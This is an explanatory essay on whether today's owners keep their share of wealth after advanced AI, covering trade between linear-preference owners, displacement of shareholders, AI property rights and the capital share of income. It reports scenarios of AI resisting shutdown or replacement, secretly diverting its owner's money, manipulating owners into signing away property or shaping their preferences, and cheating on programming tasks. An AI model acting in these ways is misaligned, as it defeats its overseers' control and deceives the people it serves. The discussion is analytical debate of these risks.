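Markets may not keep rearranging holdings forever, though. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a point of "technological maturity", when people or machines have discovered essentially everything there is to discover. After that, new inventions would no longer upset existing holdings. If star systems were also much easier to defend than to conquer, their owners could keep them indefinitely. Some systems might change hands through sales or gifts, but the final allocation would still depend very heavily on the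 first one. Newcomers would also have less room to launch solar collectors once somebody owned every star within reach.

The first claim to an unowned star system differs from a trade because a claimant who pays nothing gets the whole value as a windfall. Goldstein and Salib think auctions might work better than egalitarian schemes. Forethought objects that the richest bidders at the time would be the most able to buy, and might lock in their economic power. In a competitive auction, however, the winner pays roughly what the claim is worth, so winning barely changes the winner's share of wealth. The effect on the distribution of wealth then depends largely on who receives the payment.

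### Owners who want as much as possible

The arguments so far assume that owners want to trade, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think the very rich may have little reason to. People usually trade because they have a lot of one thing and little of another, as when someone with a hundred loaves and no wine gives up a few loaves for a bottle. That reason doesn't apply to an owner who has linear preferences, valuing each further unit of resources as much as the one before, and doesn't discount the future, valuing something received later as much as the same thing now.

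Suppose Annie and Bob each own 50 galaxies. Annie wants as many temples to her god as possible, and Bob wants as many as possible to his. Neither cares where or when the temples are built. Swapping one galaxy for another would gain them nothing, and at any other rate one of them would lose, so they will keep the galaxies they started with. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that their shared interest in worship doesn't help them trade, because nobody can worship both gods with the same temple. Either of them would probably gain more from trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

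Most people today don't have preferences like these, but great wealth could make them more important. For example, an owner might spend money only on comfort and on monuments to herself. Each unit spent on monuments is worth 1 to her, while the next unit spent on comfort is worth 1,000/*c* once she has spent *c* units on it. She therefore spends her first 1,000 units on comfort and the rest on monuments. Monuments get half of her money if she has 2,000 units and 99.9% if she has a million. As her example shows, linear preferences don't have to be generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might collect galaxies like stamps or want ever more blissful copies of themselves.

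They call mutual gains between owners with linear, non-discounting preferences "especially unlikely", not impossible, and they describe several ways in which trade could still pay:

- **Places.** Some owners may care most about our own solar system, or about planets suitable for living on, while others are happy with any matter anywhere. If most people would be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and a minority wants as many happy beings as possible, the minority could take all the other reachable galaxies and both groups would get almost everything they want.
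- **Times.** An impatient owner can sell a distant galaxy to a patient one in return for things to enjoy now.
- **Risks.** Nobody may know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. If the chance that it is empty is 50%, a cautious owner might give it up for a third of a safe galaxy, and a buyer who cares only about the expected number of galaxies would gladly agree.
- **Hybrid goods.** One owner may value only bliss and another only wisdom. If a society that is both blissful and wise is 90% as good by each owner's standard as one devoted to that owner's aim alone, pooling their equal holdings gives each of them 90% of the best possible result. Keeping their resources separate gives each of them 50%.

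Forethought's later article *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* adds that owners with linear preferences can also gain enormously by agreeing to fund something they all value.

Sales between patient and impatient owners could greatly change long-run shares. An impatient owner who sells a galaxy at a fair price and then consumes the proceeds has neither the galaxy nor the money. Patient owners could therefore acquire most of the far future's resources much sooner by trading than by saving and waiting for compound growth. This would rearrange the initial holdings, but in favour of the same people Trammell expects to win.

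### What specialisation adds

Goldstein and Salib describe a stronger version of the linear-preferences argument, in which no trade can benefit both sides, so the initial division is final. They reply that this version treats total resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in spacecraft propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and each could use the other's results. Sharing results would help even perfectly patient owners, because every year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach. Better technology could also let owners get more out of the resources they already own.

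They add that comparative advantage can make trade work between civilisations at very different levels of technology. Suppose that in a year an advanced civilisation can solve either 12 propulsion problems or 12 computing problems, and a backward one can solve either 2 propulsion problems or 6 computing problems. If each splits its time equally and they don't trade, the advanced one solves 6 of each, and the backward one solves 1 in propulsion and 3 in computing. If the backward civilisation instead works only on computing, it solves 6, and the advanced one can solve 8 in propulsion and 4 in computing. Together they solve one more problem of each kind than before. If the backward civilisation then exchanges 2.5 computing solutions for 1.5 propulsion solutions, it has 1.5 in propulsion and 3.5 in computing, and the advanced one has 6.5 of each, so both have more of each kind than they would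 without trade.

This is a good answer to the claim that owners with linear preferences have nothing to gain from each other, but it doesn't show that the initial division won't last. In the example, the advanced civilisation's share of usable propulsion solutions falls slightly, from 86% to 81%, and a different exchange rate would have given it more of the gain. Specialisation increases the total, but the shares depend on how the two sides divide the increase. If Annie and Bob both reach twice as many galaxies by working together, each still has half.

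### Research by machines that somebody owns

New ideas are more likely to change the shares of wealth. An inventor with no capital can become rich by finding a better use for resources that other people own, and Goldstein and Salib are right that owning a resource does not give anyone a monopoly on finding better uses for it. But if AI systems do the research, their owners will probably collect the profits, as Trammell expects them to collect the founders' share of new companies. Goldstein and Salib themselves note that if AI systems faithfully serve the people who deploy them, richer people will in effect be able to deploy more labour.

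The largest owners might even increase their share. A comment under *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an argument that if economies grow faster as they get bigger, an owner who starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade would gain an ever larger share. Suppose two owners have 60 and 40 units, and each one's annual growth rate, in percent, is a tenth of its size, so that they start at 6% and 4%. After ten years they would have about 134 and 65 units, and the larger owner's share would have risen from 60% to 67.5%. Trading all their discoveries would make them grow at the same rate, which would help the smaller owner by keeping the shares at 60% and 40%.

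Ideas also spread without trade. Goldstein and Salib point out that without patents or similar policies, nearly all the benefit of a scientific discovery goes to people other than the discoverer, since everyone can use it at once. This limits how much an incumbent can gain from owning the best research machines. But the people who can make a fortune from a free idea are mostly those with machines and materials to apply it to. Everyone else benefits mainly from cheaper and better products.

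The effect of innovation on the initial holdings therefore depends on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib list several possibilities in their discussion of democracy. If cheap models can do most valuable work almost as well as the best ones, many people could own capable AI, and a newcomer with a good idea might still overtake an incumbent. If a handful of companies own the leading systems, most of the profit from new ideas would go to their shareholders, though customers would get some of it if competition were fierce. A government that owned a single dominant system could distribute the gains however it liked. Billions of AI agents might instead own themselves and sell their labour to pay for energy and computing power. MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep the surplus from the systems' work. If that failed, or if the law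 freed the systems anyway, the systems would own much of the new wealth.

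## The view that present owners will be displaced

Daniel, the shareholder who lives on dividends, could be displaced in three ways. Other people might build new fortunes much larger than his. AI systems that own property might become richer than him and everyone else. Or he might keep all his shares while managers he can neither understand nor dismiss make all the decisions.

If other people replace the present owners, humans still own everything and only the individual owners change. If AI systems replace them, the human share of wealth shrinks. If managers take over the decisions but the owners keep their assets, the change will not appear in wealth statistics. Any of these changes could happen peacefully, through ordinary business, or because whoever holds power stops honouring existing property titles.

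### Losing ground while the law holds

Beren Millidge gives five reasons why people could start with all the capital and still lose their commanding position without war or confiscation. The first is that capital changes form. It was mostly farmland until factories and railways began to earn far more, which is how Millidge explains the decline of landed aristocracies. The next forms might include computing power, AI systems and things nobody can name yet. In the earlier example of land and AI equity, an owner could stay safe by holding some of both before prices moved, but owners can't do this with assets that don't exist yet.

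Old assets may also lose value quickly. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) lists the rate at which equipment wears out as one of many factors in Trammell's argument. If better chips cut the value of existing ones by a third every year, an owner has to reinvest a third of the chips' value each year to keep the value of the holding constant.

Millidge's second reason is that spreading money across the whole economy is difficult. Suppose a fund holds 1% of every existing company, and these companies are worth 100 in total. Over the next decade they grow to 500, while newly founded companies reach another 500. The fund's holdings have grown from 1 to 5, but its share of the total has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. New firms in fast-growing industries often need little outside money, so outsiders get few chances to buy in early. Even today no fund holds every start-up in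 Silicon Valley, and savers who invest in them through a pension fund pay a chain of middlemen.

The third reason is that human owners bargaining with independent AI firms probably could not capture everything the firms earn from their capital. Suppose people own all the computing power and act together as a monopoly. Three AI firms each want an hour of it, which would earn them $100, $60 and $20. If the owners have to charge every firm the same price, their best choice is $60, which brings in $120 from two customers. The most productive firm then keeps $40, which it can invest. To capture everything, the owners would have to charge each firm exactly what the hour is worth to it. In a new and fast-changing industry, only the firm is likely to know that, if anyone does.

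### The arithmetic of leakage

Millidge's fourth reason is that even a small leak adds up. If existing owners lose a fraction *x* of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, and none of it comes back, what they have left after *n* rounds is

(1 − *x*)ⁿ.

If the original owners lose 1% of their remaining share each round, they have about 90% after ten rounds, just under 50% after 69 and 10% after about 229. Millidge adds that faster growth shortens the rounds, so their wealth could grow faster than ever while their share also falls faster than ever.

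How long this takes depends heavily on whether existing owners lose 1% of everything they own each year or 1% of that year's gains from their capital. If the economy grows by 20% a year and they lose 1% of the gains, their wealth grows by 19.8% a year and their share takes about 416 years to halve. By then the economy would be nearly 10³³ times its original size, and growth would surely have hit physical limits long before. If they lose 10% of the gains, their share halves in about 41 years, and if they lose half, it halves in eight.

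How much new value goes to newcomers therefore matters more than whether any does. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, which would put displacement at the fast end of that range. But today's newcomers are people, who own their labour and ideas, so the figure is weak evidence about AI newcomers, which may have no right to own anything.

The calculation also assumes that no wealth returns to existing owners. AI firms might rent land from people, buy energy from them or lose money in deals with them. If existing owners lose 1% of their holdings each round but gain 4% of the newcomers' holdings, their share settles at 80%. The human share will dwindle towards zero, as Millidge expects, only if the percentage gained each round is tiny compared with the percentage lost.

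### AI systems that are themselves property

If a company owns an AI that invents a valuable drug, the company also owns the drug. If the company then sells the drug too cheaply, the gain goes to its customers or to other firms, which also have human owners, so humanity's share stays at 100%.

A commenter under *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* similarly replies that if people can make AI reliably loyal without making it less competitive, owners won't have to worry about disloyal agents and will know as much as any independent AI does. The commenter compares this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who own a given share of the capital also have the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. People would then probably keep most of the capital even if some independent AI systems existed.

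Millidge partly agrees. Companies have little direct reason to build AI that works for itself, so Millidge expects such systems to come from mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy, and wants governments to prevent this. Another commenter is less hopeful, because an agent that can pursue goals over years is worth more to an employer than one that can't. Even if that is true, a firm can own an AI that plans ten years ahead and keep the rights to everything it earns. It is harder to know whether the AI would go along with this. If it secretly diverted money to its own projects, the firm would lose that money despite legally owning the AI.

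Even a perfectly loyal AI could take wealth away from people. Suppose a philanthropist leaves a fortune to a foundation and instructs its AI trustee to advance mathematics and reinvest whatever the foundation earns. The trustee does so for three hundred years. No living person receives the income or has any say in how the foundation spends it, and if the foundation saves more than everyone else, it ends up with most of the world's capital. In *Dos Capital*, a review of Trammell and Patel's essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it funny that they treat charitable trusts, but not AI systems, as a growing pool of capital.

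### When titles stop being honoured

All of this assumes that somebody keeps enforcing property law. Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, thinks that is the least likely part of the scenario. The post argues against the idea that shares in an AI company might one day be worth moons and galaxies. Lermen argues that property titles are entries in government databases that matter only because somebody powerful enforces them, and that a superintelligent AI would be more powerful than any of today's enforcers.

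Lermen goes through several kinds of AI and finds no reason to expect any of them to protect today's shareholders:

- An AI loyal to a chief executive would let that executive ignore a board with the legal right to fire him.
- An AI with goals of its own would rather use the universe for those goals than hand it to people who might replace the AI later.
- An AI that respected contracts to the letter could talk owners into signing their property away.
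- Many AI systems with different goals might recognise one another's property without recognising anything that belongs to people.
- An AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

In the last case, unlike the others, people in general might do extremely well, and only those who expected their shares to buy a galaxy would be disappointed.

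One commenter objects that ownership doesn't need a state, since many animals respect territories. The biologist John Maynard Smith explained this with game theory. Suppose two animals want a territory worth 10, and losing a fight counts as −30. If both always fight, each wins half the time and averages −10. Now suppose the first to arrive fights and the latecomer always leaves. If each is first half the time, each averages 5. An animal that always fights would average 0 among neighbours who follow this rule, so the rule is stable.

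These numbers depend on the animals being evenly matched. If a latecomer wins 99% of fights, attacking the owner is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30, or 9.6, and walking away is worth nothing. Under the model, AI systems of similar strength have a reason to respect one another's claims, as Lermen already allows, but no reason to respect the claims of people who can't fight back.

Owners could also lose their property while the state stays intact. *Keeping Capital Is the Challenge*, a forum post, points out that investors rely on proof of what they own. If AI makes it easy to forge any record, message or video, someone might take an investor's stake and leave the investor unable to prove it in court. The post suggests that trustworthy institutions could prevent this, but doesn't assume they will exist.

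Distance makes enforcement even harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes an aggressor conquering an occupied galaxy, which nearby galaxies may not find out about for millions of years. No court or army could respond in time, so a claim to a distant galaxy would need protection already in place there.

### Whether AI could carry the law through the transition

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, agrees in a comment on *On Owning Galaxies* that property rights might not survive, and that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. But he defends the survival of property rights as one of many possible scenarios.

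The reply starts from the specification, or spec, a document in which an AI company describes how its models should behave. Alexander expects future specs to contain the kind of instructions one would give a good remote worker: serve the users well, don't break national law, and defer to a corporate board in certain circumstances. If companies get AI to follow the spec in the spirit they intended, there may be little time to change the approach before the AI becomes superintelligent. Policymakers would then ask it how to get through that period safely. Existing law and money could carry on, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because a revolution would still be hard to organise.

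A chief executive would struggle to rewrite the spec in secret. According to Alexander, he would have to replace the company's alignment team with people who were both obedient and extremely competent, and have them retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. He would also need a lead so large that no other company or country could stop him.

Other commenters doubt both parts of this claim. One says current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests they haven't really absorbed their specs. Alexander answers that no alignment method yet works in every situation, but if humanity survives, some method must have worked, and this one seems as good a candidate as any. Another commenter thinks the danger is a whole company turning its AI against the rest of the world, which wouldn't require the executive to deceive his own staff.

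Lermen adds that OpenAI's spec was written for chatbots and tells models not to act as enforcers of the law. But an AI could obey property law without enforcing it, as most people do. The police and the courts would still have to be strong enough to enforce it.

Alexander's scenario better supports the claim that money survives than the claim that shareholders keep control. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Alexander recommends as a fuller account, an "Oversight Committee" ends up in charge of the AI. One commenter reads this as a new ruling class replacing the shareholders. Alexander replies that a chief executive couldn't take control alone and would need at least some of the business and government leaders who form the committee. Those leaders might keep money around for the same reasons that people in power do now, and wealth still exists at the end of the story. The commenter and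 Alexander could both be right, since Daniel's shares might pay enormous dividends even if a seat on the committee mattered far more than any number of shares.

### Whether the human share of capital goes to zero

Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Trammell and Patel worry about inequality among people when people may not own much of anything. In Mowshowitz's summary, Kulveit expects the human share of both capital and useful military power to fall to zero. People could then no longer make effective threats, and they would also lose control over the state.

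Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, traces the problem to assumptions so familiar that economists rarely state them. In standard models, capital is something people own, labour is something people do, and all consumption is ultimately for people. An AI could blur these distinctions because it can be manufactured like a machine, make decisions like a worker and, if it has goals and money of its own, spend like a consumer. Kulveit wants economists who model the future to say whether AI systems own capital in their models and what kind of government goes with the economy they describe.

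This doesn't refute Trammell and Patel's claim, because the claim is conditional. Mowshowitz lists eight conditions behind it and marks four as implicit: that people survive and thrive, that they remain the main holders of capital, that they stay in control of their decisions, and that property claims hold at any scale. Mowshowitz agrees that if all eight are true, inequality grows without limit. The dispute is about whether anyone should plan for a world that meets these conditions.

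Kulveit puts the chance of Trammell's central assumptions holding at about one in a hundred. A calculation in the same post shows how an estimate can get so low. If an analysis makes ten crucial assumptions and each has a 60% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 0.6% of the time. This treats the assumptions as independent, but several of them are probably correlated, because people who have managed to make AI loyal are also more likely to survive, keep their capital and enforce their laws. If one assumption being right guaranteed the rest, the chance of all ten would be 60%. The true probability is presumably somewhere in between, and nobody has good evidence about where.

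### Giving AI systems property of their own

Some writers think that letting AI systems own things would make human property safer. An AI would first need legal personality, the status that lets a company own things and sign contracts in its own name. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, examines how that concept has evolved and how advanced AI might affect it.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the danger of conflict between people and an AI with incompatible goals. People would want to switch it off, it would want to prevent that, and each side's fear would give the other a reason to strike first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do best for themselves by attacking, although both would be better off at peace. The numbers below are only an illustration, with the human payoff first:

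| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

People and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the victim couldn't sue. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off wouldn't help either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it.

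Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People could then make small trades with AIs, such as computing power for a cancer cure, and courts could enforce each deal. If the prospect of many such trades adds 4 to each side's payoff from peace, each side gets 7 if both stay peaceful, but only 5 if it attacks a peaceful partner. Either side would still attack if it expected an attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. The law already gives these rights to corporations, which Salib and Goldstein describe as capable, goal-seeking and misaligned.

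Trade of this kind requires people to have something worth buying. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, tries to avoid that assumption. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. By the same argument, AI systems that owned property would have a reason not to rob people, even people who did no work.

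Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objects that AI systems might agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi answers that AI systems that are useful today will later become obsolete. A system that expects newer models to replace it, and hopes to live on its savings, wouldn't want a rule that the useless lose their property. This answer works only if progress continues, old systems can't be upgraded to keep up, and AI systems care about what happens to them after they become obsolete.

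Assadi also accepts that a single AI able to defeat everyone wouldn't need anybody's trust, and that AI systems able to coordinate perfectly might rob people without fearing one another. The argument therefore depends on AI joining the economy gradually and in many varieties. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, and anyone who thinks it much more likely has less reason to rely on this proposal.

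### Safe property and a shrinking share

Even if Assadi is right about theft, people could still end up owning very little. Their share would drop as soon as the law stopped them from owning AI systems. If those systems made up 30% of all wealth, humanity's share would fall from 100% to 70% without any theft. When Filan asked what people would have left, Assadi mentioned land, data and computing companies, and even the companies that make AI.

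AI systems could come to own most wealth by saving a larger share of their income than people do. Suppose they start with only 1% of all wealth and save 95% of their income, while people save 60% of theirs, and both earn 20% a year. AI systems would own half of everything after about 76 years and 99% after about 152. By then people would be about 29 million times richer than at the start, and none of their property would have been stolen. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems with property rights would end up with all the capital even if they respected human property, and that they might also agree among themselves to take what people still owned.

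A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* raised the same worry, and its authors replied that much depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. They also mentioned cost disease, the tendency for spending to shift towards work that is hard to automate as everything else gets cheaper. This would help people only as long as such work existed and customers wanted people to do it.

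Two other things might slow the AI systems' accumulation of wealth. If they can copy themselves cheaply, the copies will compete for work until their pay barely covers the computing power they run on, and whoever owns the chips will collect most of it. Assadi also argues that companies would have to train AI that wants to repay its training costs, which would give them a commercial reason to solve alignment. An AI that willingly handed over all its earnings would never build up a fortune, but with no property to lose, it would also have less of the stake in the legal system that was supposed to make people safe.

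### Holding shares without deciding anything

Millidge's fifth reason is that owners have little control over the companies they invest in. Managers know the business from working on it full time, while an investor with small stakes in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. Millidge says that in practice ownership mostly lets investors stop the worst abuses. Companies run by AI would be even harder to supervise, because the AI managers would think faster than the owners, know more and coordinate better with each other. People might therefore lose control permanently while they still legally owned nearly everything.

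Owners could use their own AI to read the accounts and question the managers. If that AI is loyal and as capable as the managers, it removes much of the gap in knowledge between managers and owners. Otherwise, owners have a second system to supervise.

Information wouldn't help an owner if an AI had shaped what he wanted. Kulveit compares people living alongside much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them by pointing out consequences or showing her something new, and she may well end up sharing their religion. An AI adviser might influence Daniel in the same way. He would still sign every order himself and vote all his shares, but anyone trying to work out who controlled his fortune would have to ask how he had formed his preferences.

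Shareholders might never vote on the most important decisions. A commenter under *On Owning Galaxies* finds it plausible that AI will do what some group of people intends, but sees no reason why that group should be the shareholders. The directors and engineers who write an AI's instructions can shape its values, while most shareholders would have no direct way to influence them during the transition. Any remaining property rights would then depend on what those insiders chose to allow, so Daniel might keep his initial fraction of the world only as long as they permitted it.

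## Whether income from capital will crowd out wages

Unequal ownership of something increases income inequality much only if that thing earns a large share of all income. Trammell points out that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, which adds very little to income inequality because carrots bring in so little money. Capital earns far more, but in rich countries it has usually earned less than labour.

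Suppose a rich group owns 40% of all capital and earns 5% of all wages. If capital earns 35% of total income, the group receives about 17% of that total. With the same holdings, it would receive about 35% if capital's share of income rose to 84%, and barely more than 5% if that share fell to 0.5%. All three capital shares come from one textbook model, and which one applies depends on how easily machines replace workers.

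### How the elasticity determines the capital share

Economists often describe production with the function

*Y* = [*aK*ᵖ + (1 − *a*)*L*ᵖ]^(1/*p*),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is the weight of capital in production. The exponent *p* sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). If competition pays capital and labour what the last unit of each adds to output, the capital share is

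*aK*ᵖ / [*aK*ᵖ + (1 − *a*)*L*ᵖ].

Let *a* be 0.35 and let *K*, *L* and *Y* all start at 1, so capital earns 35% of income. Then let capital grow a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, then *p* is −1 and the capital share falls to 0.0035/0.6535, or about 0.5%. If the elasticity is 2, then *p* is 0.5 and the share rises to 3.5/4.15, or about 84%. If the elasticity is 1, the share stays at 35%.

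| | Output | Total wages | Capital income | Capital share | Yearly return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 35% | 35% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 0.008 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Elasticity 1 | 5.01 | 3.26 | 1.75 | 35% | 1.8% |
| Elasticity 2 | 17.2 | 2.70 | 14.5 | 84% | 14.5% |

When the elasticity is 0.5, owners end up with a hundred times as much capital but only about 2% of their former income. Trammell compares them to people who own all the oases in a desert and keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp. They have far more water to sell, but the price has fallen proportionally more, so the benefit goes to everyone who uses water.

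Wages rise in every row of the table, so capital can crowd out wages as a share of income while workers get richer. In this model, adding more machines never lowers wages, but better machines can, as they did for Maria, the bookkeeper. Suppose capital has already reached 100, the elasticity is 2, and a new technology raises *a* from 0.35 to 0.95. Output rises from 17 to 91, but total wages fall from 2.70 to 0.48, which is less than workers earned before capital began to grow.

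Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if that guarantees a wage above zero, the wage could be too low to live on. In a comment that *Dos Capital* quotes, Paul Crowley asks why anyone would employ a person if a model could do the same work better, faster and for less than the person's food costs.

### What the past suggests

Most evidence puts the elasticity below one, which makes capital and labour gross complements. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and estimated a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias,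 comparisons between countries, and studies that ignored information about the return on capital.

The exact elasticity matters a lot. In the example above, a hundredfold rise in capital would cut the capital share to 21% if the elasticity were 0.87, but to 0.2% if it were 0.45.

Either result seems inconsistent with the historical record, because capital per worker has grown enormously and the capital share hasn't collapsed. In 1939 Keynes called the stability of the shares "one of the most surprising, yet best-established, facts" in economic statistics. The usual explanation is that inventions made workers more productive at the same time. If every worker in the example could do the work of a hundred, effective labour would grow as fast as capital, output would rise a hundredfold, and the capital share would still be 35%. Trammell compares this to spending on left and right shoes, which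 stays in proportion because people need both.

Piketty interpreted the same history differently, arguing that capital has replaced labour easily for hundreds of years, so saving by the rich has nearly always widened the income gap. According to Trammell, Piketty's only evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when both countries had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now. If capital and labour were complements, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped.

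The dip may have other causes. Wars had destroyed a lot of capital but left the workers and technology to make use of new machines, so both countries could rebuild for a while without returns falling much. Their governments also regulated capital unusually heavily. Trammell cites a 2014 reply by the economist Rognlie, who adjusted for depreciation and changing prices and excluded housing. On those figures, the amount of capital and the capital share moved in opposite directions after all, as one would expect if capital and labor are complements.

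Piketty's reading also does not easily explain why most inventions save labour. If capital were already a good replacement for labour, inventors should have focused on making capital more productive. With a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, for example, making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient. Growth should also have sped up, since each advance would have let capital multiply faster, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

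### The recent fall in labour's share

Labor's share of income has become less stable in the United States. From the Second World War until early this century, workers received between 60% and 65% of income, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) reports a record low, and the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the third-quarter share 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, below its level a year earlier.

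These figures cover only businesses outside farming. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits also fell, to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

AI can't explain most of the fall in workers' share of income. A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the business-sector share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall came before people used chatbots at work. The fall also doesn't prove that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has risen above one, because companies that gain the power to charge higher prices can take a larger share of income at any elasticity. And owners don't keep all the income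 that workers don't receive, since part of it pays for replacing worn-out equipment.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but he saw signs of it replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. That could affect other wages later, since people usually learn senior work by doing junior work. Reuters reports that Barr thinks a lot depends on whether AI becomes a cheap commodity or a few winning companies capture most of the gains.

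### Why full automation could break the pattern

All the historical estimates are based on machines that need people. Extra hammers are of little use without more workers to swing them, but extra robots can work without people. Trammell therefore expects capital and labour to become gross substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above one, when machines can do all the work.

A high price for robots would only delay this. If a robot that can do everything Maria does costs $500,000 a year, nobody would buy it while she earns $60,000. But if wages grow by 2% a year, they will pass $500,000 after about 107 years, and the robot will then be cheaper. Trammell thinks that if wages keep growing, it must eventually become profitable to build machines that fully replace people, as long as such machines are possible at some price.

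In *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor* (2021), Mookherjee and Ray give formal conditions for labour's share of income to fall to zero. Robots have to be able to produce more robots, and enough households have to be patient enough to keep saving. The way people divide their spending must also eventually stop changing as they get richer. Otherwise, workers could keep moving into the industries that rich customers increasingly favoured. Wages could still rise forever, as long as they rose more slowly than income from capital.

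### Whether capital can keep accumulating

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but thinks that a share of 100% requires extreme assumptions. Either capital and labour would have to be perfect substitutes, so that people have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital would have to grow without limit relative to labour.

Capital can grow without limit only if the next machine is worth buying however many already exist. That machine must earn enough to cover its depreciation plus the return savers require to delay spending. If it would earn less than this, even at a level of capital far beyond today's, people stop adding to the stock and the capital share settles below 100%. This could happen even if the machines work as well as ever, because customers may not be willing to pay much for the trillionth computer chip.

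Fast progress raises the hurdle because new equipment makes old equipment obsolete. Trammell cites an estimate that graphics processors, the chips used for AI, lose 30% of their value a year, compared with the old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital. Albrecht adds about 3% for savers' impatience, for a hurdle of 33%. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital starts at 35% and falls towards 0.35², or about 12%. If all capital depreciated as fast as these chips and technology stood still, capital would stop growing after only a 20% increase, when its share of income would be about 37%.

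But most capital isn't chips, and the result depends heavily on the depreciation rate. At 10% depreciation, the hurdle is 13%, and capital grows about 920-fold before stalling, when it earns 94% of income. At 5%, the hurdle is 8% and accumulation never stalls. The example favours capital, though, by starting it at only one year's output. If capital starts at three years' output, the return begins at about 12% and falls towards 4%. With an 8% hurdle, accumulation then stops when capital has grown nearly fourfold and earns about half of all income.

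Improving technology weakens the objection considerably. Suppose chips lose 30% of their value each year only because the same computing power keeps getting 30% cheaper. The old chips still do as much work. Computing power that costs $100 today has to earn about $33 in its first year, but three years later the same amount costs $34 and has to earn only about $11. The return in the example never falls below about $12, so buying more becomes worthwhile again. If technology did stop improving, chips would no longer become obsolete, and their depreciation would probably be much lower than 30%. Accumulation would stall early if the required return stayed high while technology stood still, but those two conditions are unlikely to occur together.

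Albrecht recognises that robots building robots could make investment cheaper and lower the hurdle. The objection is that this effect must be strong enough at every level of capital, forever, and nobody has shown that it would be.

Whether the capital share reaches 100% may not matter much for income inequality. The group with 40% of capital and 5% of wages would receive 33% of total income at a capital share of 80%, compared with 40% if wages disappeared. But the remaining wages matter more for whether early owners keep their share of capital. At a capital share of 80%, an owner who has no job and saves at the same rate as everyone else would fall from 1% of the world's capital to about 0.25% by the time total capital had doubled ten times.

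### Land and other natural resources

Albrecht gives land as one example of something that could make returns fall, since robot factories need space as well as materials and energy. Trammell thinks natural resources may keep earning only a small share of income for a long time. But if people eventually filled the world with solar panels and factories, that share would presumably rise towards 100%.

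A shortage of land could stop machines from multiplying, but it wouldn't restore workers' old share of income. Land is like the oasis in the desert example when nobody can dig another one, so its owners can keep charging a high price. Capital includes land here, so the capital share could approach 100% even if new machines earned almost nothing. The gains would go to landowners instead of robot owners, and workers would benefit only if they also had something scarce to sell.

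### Goods that buyers want people to make

Human work might be scarce if customers insisted on having people do it. Suppose output grows a hundredfold and people spend 20% of all income on human athletes, cooks and carers, whose work needs no machines. Labour's share of income would fall from 65% to 20%, but total wages would be about 31 times their original level. Total wages would fall below that level only if customers spent less than 0.65% of income on human work.

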